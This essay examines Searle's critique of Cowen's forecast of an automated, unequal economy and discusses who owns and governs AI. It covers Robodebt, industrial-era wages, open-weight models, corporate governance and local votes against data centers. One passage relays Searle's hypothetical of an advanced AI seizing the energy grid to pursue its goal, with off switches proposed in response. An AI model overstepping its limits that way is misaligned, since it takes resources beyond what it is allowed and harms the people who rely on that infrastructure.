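Robodebt is very close to what Searle predicted, including the use of debt collectors. But it needed only simple division, not AI. The government chose to trust the result and put the burden of proof on claimants, and it could have done the same with clerks and calculators, only more slowly. Searle's forecast holds up well here because it depends so little on how capable machines become. Robodebt also makes Cowen's prediction of a shrinking safety net look plausible, since a government can shrink it by making benefits risky to claim as well as by cutting them.

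### How much like the 1840s?

Searle makes a looser comparison in the essay than in its title, calling Cowen's world "more akin to the 1940's or even the 1840's" than to anything people have since considered normal. He offers no figures, but Allen (2009) found in *Engels’ pause* that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

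Allen attributes the pause to new technology that made factories and machines extremely profitable. Capital's share of national income doubled, from about 20% to over 40%. The owners saved part of their profits and built more factories, and once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages rose along with productivity. This makes the 1840s an awkward choice for Searle, because on Allen's figures the worst was ending by then, although the pause had lasted 60 years, longer than most working lives.

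Other historians doubt that owners gained at workers' expense. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrects Allen's 46% to 39% and argues that labor's share barely changed. Labor's share is the average wage divided by output per worker, and Crafts points out that both should be adjusted by the same prices, those of the country's output. British factories made cotton ever cheaper, so wages rose faster relative to the prices of what the country produced than to the prices of what a family had to buy. Crafts estimates that labor received about 56% of national income in 1800 and 60% in 1860, and that profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents. He concludes that anyone looking for a case of technology badly reducing labor's share "must look elsewhere." ITIF, a think tank that favors new technology, likewise calls the pessimistic history "at best contested"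 in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*.

Crafts still found that workers' living standards rose by less than 12% in the 50 years to 1820, so ordinary people waited a long time for better lives, whoever got the profits. The later recovery isn't much reassurance about AI either. In Allen's model, more machines eventually raised wages because the machines needed workers. If machines can do nearly the whole job, building more of them need not raise anyone's pay.

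Searle's comparison works better for the treatment of the poor than for wages. Britain's Poor Law of 1834 aimed to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse to get help, on the theory that harsh conditions would teach them to support themselves. Cowen describes a state that spends little and schools that teach Victorian virtues, which belong to the same tradition.

### Decisions nobody understands

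Searle also objects to Cowen's view of knowledge. Cowen predicts that machines will devise scientific theories too complex for any human to follow, after which "intelligibility will seem like a legacy from the very distant past." Intelligibility is how well people can understand how a decision, theory or system works. Searle finds it missing throughout the book, as in the "ugly" moves of chess programs and the workers who succeed by putting their faith in a machine. He fears that this lack of intelligibility "drives conspiracy theories, paranoia, and superstition, and political immobility." He argues that science is the only picture of the world that everybody can share and that also guides action reliably, so losing it would be a disaster.

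Benzon had a different objection to the same passage in Cowen. He asked how even the best cosmologist could tell a machine's theory from impressive nonsense if she couldn't understand it. Cowen suggested that a second genius machine could check the first, but she would have no better reason to believe that one. Benzon also doubted that machines would become formidable researchers, though later progress has made that doubt outdated. His question about trust has at least a partial answer. Mathematicians can rely on a proof checker, and people can test a cosmological theory's predictions against telescope observations. Trust doesn't always require understanding either, since doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone knew how it worked.

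People can also learn from machines. In a study published in 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself the game, and showed examples to four grandmasters. All four got better at solving positions that used those concepts. The researchers had selected concepts that seemed teachable, so there may be others that no human could learn. Still, some moves that looked ugly in 2013 were based on ideas that people hadn't understood yet.

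Searle's political claim needs a step that he doesn't supply. Most people already can't follow quantum mechanics or the design of a vaccine, and societies manage because they have experts whom others can question. Conspiracy theories also flourish about events that are easy to understand. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple, yet claimants couldn't get a straight answer about it, and their bigger problem was that nobody would take responsibility for the decision.

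### Is the outcome settled?

Searle's broadest objection is that Cowen treats a political outcome as a "fait accompli." He suspects that Cowen wants this future. The suspicion is unfair, since a person can predict something without liking it, and Cowen gave a reason for his prediction, which is that old electorates block deep reform. Searle urges readers to "decide to prove him wrong" but offers no evidence against that reason.

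Turner takes a position between the two in *Capitalism in the Age of Robots*, arguing that rising inequality in rich countries is inevitable "unless we choose deliberately offsetting policies." The United States briefly adopted such a policy in 2021, when Congress enlarged the child tax credit and paid much of it monthly, including to parents with no earnings. Child poverty, on the Census Bureau's measure that counts such benefits, fell to a record low of 5.2%. The expansion lapsed at the end of the year, and in 2022 the rate was 12.4%. Cowen can point to how quickly the payments ended. But a Congress elected by one of the oldest electorates in American history had expanded the safety net within months, and Democrats failed to extend the payments because they could not win over the last of their 50 senators, Joe Manchin, so it is hard to blame such a close result on the voters' age.

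## Who owns and governs technology, and whether politics can change its course

Searle's call to prove Cowen wrong assumes that people can still choose a different future. An argument for that assumption runs through his essays, though he doesn't lay it out step by step. This is a reconstruction:

1. The same technology can serve different kinds of society.
2. Which kind it serves depends on who owns it and who governs it.
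3. People can change who owns and governs it by acting together.

He comes closest to stating the first step in his reply to Cowen on Utopia or Dystopia, where he denies that "some macabre logic of economic determinism" makes Cowen's future necessary and says the same technologies could work "in the service of a juster form of society." The second step is implicit in *Is AI a Myth?*, where he expects AI to help restore oligarchy unless people insist that machines serve everyone. The third is the theme of his prize-winning essay *The Cartography of the Future* (2014), which ends with humanity in control.

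Stephen Hawking stated the second step more plainly than Searle did. Common Dreams (2015) quotes him as writing that everyone could enjoy "luxurious leisure if the machine-produced wealth is shared," but that most people could end up miserably poor if the machines' owners lobbied successfully against sharing it. Hawking was writing about ownership, the claim on an asset and its profits. People other than the owners can hold the power to govern the asset, which means deciding what it is for.

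### Whether technology has a direction of its own

Searle's main opponents are technological determinists, who think technology develops along a fixed path that society must follow. His usual example is Kevin Kelly, who helped found *Wired* magazine. In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly described technology as a near-living system and advised people to align themselves with its agenda. He later said of surveillance that technology "wants to be watched."

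In March 2014 Searle replied that technology doesn't want anything. Companies and security agencies want to track people, and they push research in that direction. *Kevin Kelly's WHAT TECHNOLOGY WANTS* (Boing Boing, 2010) had similarly argued that Kelly underestimated how far monopolies and captured regulators can distort technological progress.

A determinist can make a case without claiming that technology wants anything. If sensors are cheap and data is valuable, somebody will collect the data whatever the law says. The science fiction writer David Brin held something like this view, and concluded that citizens should watch the watchers instead of trying to stop them. In Utopia or Dystopia's *Privacy Strikes Back*, Searle replies that a woman whose former boyfriend is stalking her gains little from being able to watch him, because she needs the law to make him stop. The law has also restrained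 a technology that was already everywhere, although it took some 70 years. American authorities began tapping telephones in the 1890s, and they have needed a warrant since the late 1960s.

A warrant requirement works well when the police have to produce their evidence in court, but less well against an agency that never has to reveal what it collected. Searle partly acknowledges this limit. He expects an "endless cat and mouse game" and concedes that people may be able only to slow and redirect more intrusive surveillance technology, not prevent it.

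In *The Cartography of the Future* he argues against optimistic determinism because he thinks it has the better case. He accepts that people live longer, earn more and suffer less violence than before the Industrial Revolution. But technological civilization is only a little over two centuries old, and it survived the Cold War partly by luck, so its record can't establish a law of progress. He also concedes that industrialization may have been practically irresistible once it gained momentum, because it lifted so many people out of desperate poverty. He thinks rich societies have more freedom to choose. If so, his third step applies much better to Norway than to a country that is still poor.

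### Utopia as a small experiment

In that essay, subtitled "Recovering Utopia for the 21st Century" and published in *How Should Humanity Steer the Future?*, Searle proposes to revive utopia. He argues that older utopias judged society by human values, while the totalitarian movements of the 20th century claimed to know where history was going and forced people to fit. He wants to return to the older kind and test it in practice. Small communities would try radical changes, and the larger society would copy whatever worked, an approach the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal social engineering."

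On the contest's forum, Searle gave examples: communities with almost no carbon footprint, a 35-hour working week, reconciliation and community sentences in place of most imprisonment, and elementary schools that don't separate art from science. People could then argue about real places instead of ideologies.

One reader, Merryman, warned against confusing ideals with absolutes. In the same discussion, Searle posted a passage he had cut for length, in which he called for a public research budget for social innovation. He expected almost all the experiments to fail and thought this was nearly the point, since future politicians could learn from their failures in a very small society before they governed a large one. He didn't discuss how the residents of these small societies would view the experiments.

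When another reader asked how a successful experiment would spread, Searle answered that people would be able to see it. Iceland has since tested something close to his 35-hour week. Between 2015 and 2019, the city of Reykjavík and the national government cut the hours of about 2,500 workers from 40 a week to 35 or 36 without cutting their pay. Haraldsson and Kellam (2021), in *Going Public*, reported that productivity stayed the same or improved in most workplaces. By then unions had won shorter hours, or the right to negotiate them, for about 86% of Iceland's workers, although most actual cuts were much smaller than in the trials.

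Iceland's experience with a shorter working week supports Searle's idea that a small trial can change a whole country. But unions spread the change there, and his plan has no equivalent of them. It is also hard to see how a small community could test a different way of owning AI. The community can shorten its own working week, but it would still have to get its AI from whoever could afford to build it.

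### The choice people cannot make

*The Kingdom of Machines*, a May 2014 essay from Utopia or Dystopia, argues that collective choice has limits. It discusses Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a traveler finds a country that has destroyed its machines. A book had persuaded the inhabitants that machines evolve as living things do and might one day supersede humanity. The book's author thinks machines are no less of a threat because they need people to reproduce, since red clover needs bumblebees and nobody says that it has no reproductive system.

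Butler also saw why other countries couldn't follow Erewhon. Steam power had allowed the population to grow, and giving it up suddenly would be like doubling the number of people without any more food. Searle agrees and calls abandoning machines "a choice we cannot make." He adds that only a technological civilization could carry life to another home before the sun makes the earth uninhabitable.

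This is compatible with the claim that people can change who owns and governs machines, but it means they have limited time to make some of the choices. Refusing a technology is much easier before a society depends on it. If hospitals, banks and power grids come to rely on a few companies' AI, a government will find it much harder to threaten those companies with a shutdown.

Searle's nightmare was that machines would remain tied to "the endless accumulation of capital" until they needed neither living things nor human values. In the comments he distinguished three cases by how capable the machines were. Better versions of today's machines would need ordinary regulation. A very advanced system might pursue its goal regardless of the consequences, for instance by seizing the energy grid to play chess, and would require off switches and other security measures that every country followed. Sentient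 machines would need rights, and people would have to teach them to respect the sentience of others. He thought the first two cases were the most likely in his lifetime and that people should prepare for them. This was better advice than he gave six months later in *Is AI a Myth?*, when he saw little to do yet.

### Technologies that favor central control

Langdon Winner (1980) made the classic case against treating technology as neutral in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* He argued that some technologies require a particular kind of authority. His clearest example was the atomic bomb, which a society can keep safely only under a strict chain of command. Leading AI models might be a milder case. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016, or about eightyfold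 in five years. Few organizations can keep paying for that, so control tends to go to a few companies or governments.

A defender of Searle can reply that high costs don't determine who the owner is. Some countries have run their electricity grids as public services and others as private monopolies, with much the same equipment, but in both cases somebody controls the grid from the center. Similarly, the cost of training seems to rule out a world in which every town builds its own leading model, but it leaves open whether the builders answer to shareholders, voters or a dictator. A weaker version of Searle's first step therefore still holds, which is that a technology can narrow the range of societies it suits without determining which of them results.

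Searle sometimes slips toward determinism himself. In *Slavery's past and disturbingly likely future*, on Utopia or Dystopia, he writes that the main tool of an age "somehow ends up defining the shape of its political economy." He takes the idea from Lanier's remark that a computer keeps order inside itself by pushing heat onto its surroundings, which he compares to rich countries sending their pollution and social costs abroad. The comparison is only an analogy, since rich countries were sending these burdens abroad long before computers.

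The same essay's history of cotton supports his usual view much better. Drawing on the historian Sven Beckert, Searle describes how British mills at first spun cotton grown by enslaved people. After emancipation, Southern states used Jim Crow laws to keep a nominally free workforce growing it. Strong states helped create these markets, and later abolished slavery, protected workers and ended Jim Crow. But he also thinks states had lost much of this strength by the start of the 21st century, which is a problem for anyone who relies on them to govern AI.

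### Benefits without ownership, and control without it

Open-weight models complicate the claim that everything depends on who owns and governs a technology, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model this way, under a license that allowed commercial use. A small business in Ohio could use the model without owning any part of DeepSeek or paying it, and DeepSeek could not take back the downloaded copy.

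Open weights spread the benefits of existing AI widely, but they give users no say over what companies build next or whether they release it. OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but withheld those of GPT-3 a year later. Users also need computers to run a free model.

Anthropic shows how far a company's governance can be separated from its ownership. The company filed to go public on October 26, 2026, and Fortune described its governance that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote. An investor who bought every other share would have a claim on nearly all the profits but could still be outvoted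 on those matters.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing any of this power. That power ends only when fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

So asking who owns an AI company isn't enough, and Searle's second step needs both of its parts. The example also shows that people can design these arrangements. But the people who designed this one already controlled the company, and neither the founders nor the trustees answer to voters, users or those whose jobs AI might take. If the worry is rule by a small group, separating control from profit changes the group's incentives but doesn't make it much larger.

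### Is oligarchy returning?

Searle's forecast of oligarchy predates his essays on AI. In *Reflections on Abundance* (2013) he criticized the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who expected technology and rich "techno-philanthropists" to end extreme poverty. Searle hoped they would, but he pointed out that the efficiency Diamandis admired had also made the philanthropists rich. The same medical app that helps where nurses are scarce threatens livelihoods where millions of people work as nurses. He wondered whether every elite had seen its own rule as part of the natural order.

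Searle was careful about how much to blame on machines. In his essay on economists and technologists, he found Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* persuasive about the future, but noted that rising inequality was already visible in the statistics while technological unemployment was not. According to Federal Reserve figures, the richest 1% of households held about 23% of US wealth in 1989 and nearly 32% in 2025. Most of that rise came before 2014, so AI can't have caused most of it.

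Concentrated wealth amounts to oligarchy only if the rich also rule. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined 1,779 policy questions and found that the preferences of the affluent predicted what the government did, while those of the average citizen had almost no independent effect. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the questions. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time, an advantage that falls far short of oligarchy.

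The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality spirals upward unless people stop it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel ask whether AI might make him right about the future even if he was wrong about the past. Wages have slowed this spiral, but suppose robots do the work and everyone lives on investments that return 5% a year. If a rich family saves four-fifths of its return, its wealth grows by 4% a year. The wealth of a family that can save only a fifth grows by 1%. If the first family starts out ten times as rich, it will be about 43 times as rich after 50 years, and a family with no investments will have nothing. Taxes could prevent this, but the people taxed would also have the most money to spend on politics.

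### Rivalry and the room for choice

Competition is the most serious threat to Searle's third step. A company that slows down may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind a rival. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading company agreed to pause. Searle's off switches would face the same difficulty, since he wanted every country to adopt them.

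Rivals do sometimes agree, as they did when they began to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. But only a few companies made those chemicals, and substitutes were being developed. Nobody has a substitute for advanced AI that would give a government the same military and economic advantages.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2023) argue in *Power and Progress* that new technology raises wages if it makes workers more productive instead of just replacing them, and if workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. The cotton gin made American cotton very profitable, and planters used the profits to expand slavery. Acemoglu and Johnson want unions and other organizations strong enough to stand up to employers, and taxes and subsidies that favor technology useful to workers. They point to renewable energy, where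 public pressure and subsidies changed what companies invented.

This gives Searle's argument a mechanism it lacks. It also makes the problem of rivalry easier, since a country can redirect its research without giving it up. But competition helped spread solar panels once they became cheaper than coal in much of the world. An AI system that assists a worker may never be cheaper than one that replaces the worker, so the subsidies might have to continue indefinitely.

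Searle's own proposals later moved in the same direction. In *The Roots of Rage*, written early in Donald Trump's first term, he called for unions in service industries, compensation for workers who lose out to automation, and a universal basic income as "part of that mix." In *Privacy Strikes Back* he had also imagined digital "strikes," in which consumers would hide their data until companies offered better terms. These measures would give people more income and bargaining power but would not change who owns the machines.

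American voters tried a more direct method on November 3, 2026, when they voted on local measures to restrict data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* cites CNBC's count of 41 such measures in 10 states. Voters sided against the data centers almost everywhere. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents were worried about utility bills, water and air pollution.

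The votes show that people can still say no to some of the richest companies. But a town can only refuse a building, and has no say in what the AI inside would do or who would profit from it. The company can also look for another site, perhaps in a poorer town that needs the tax revenue. If enough towns refuse, building will become slower and more expensive, which gives the public some leverage. The towns would have to agree on what they wanted from the companies and bargain together to use that leverage for anything beyond lower bills and cleaner air.
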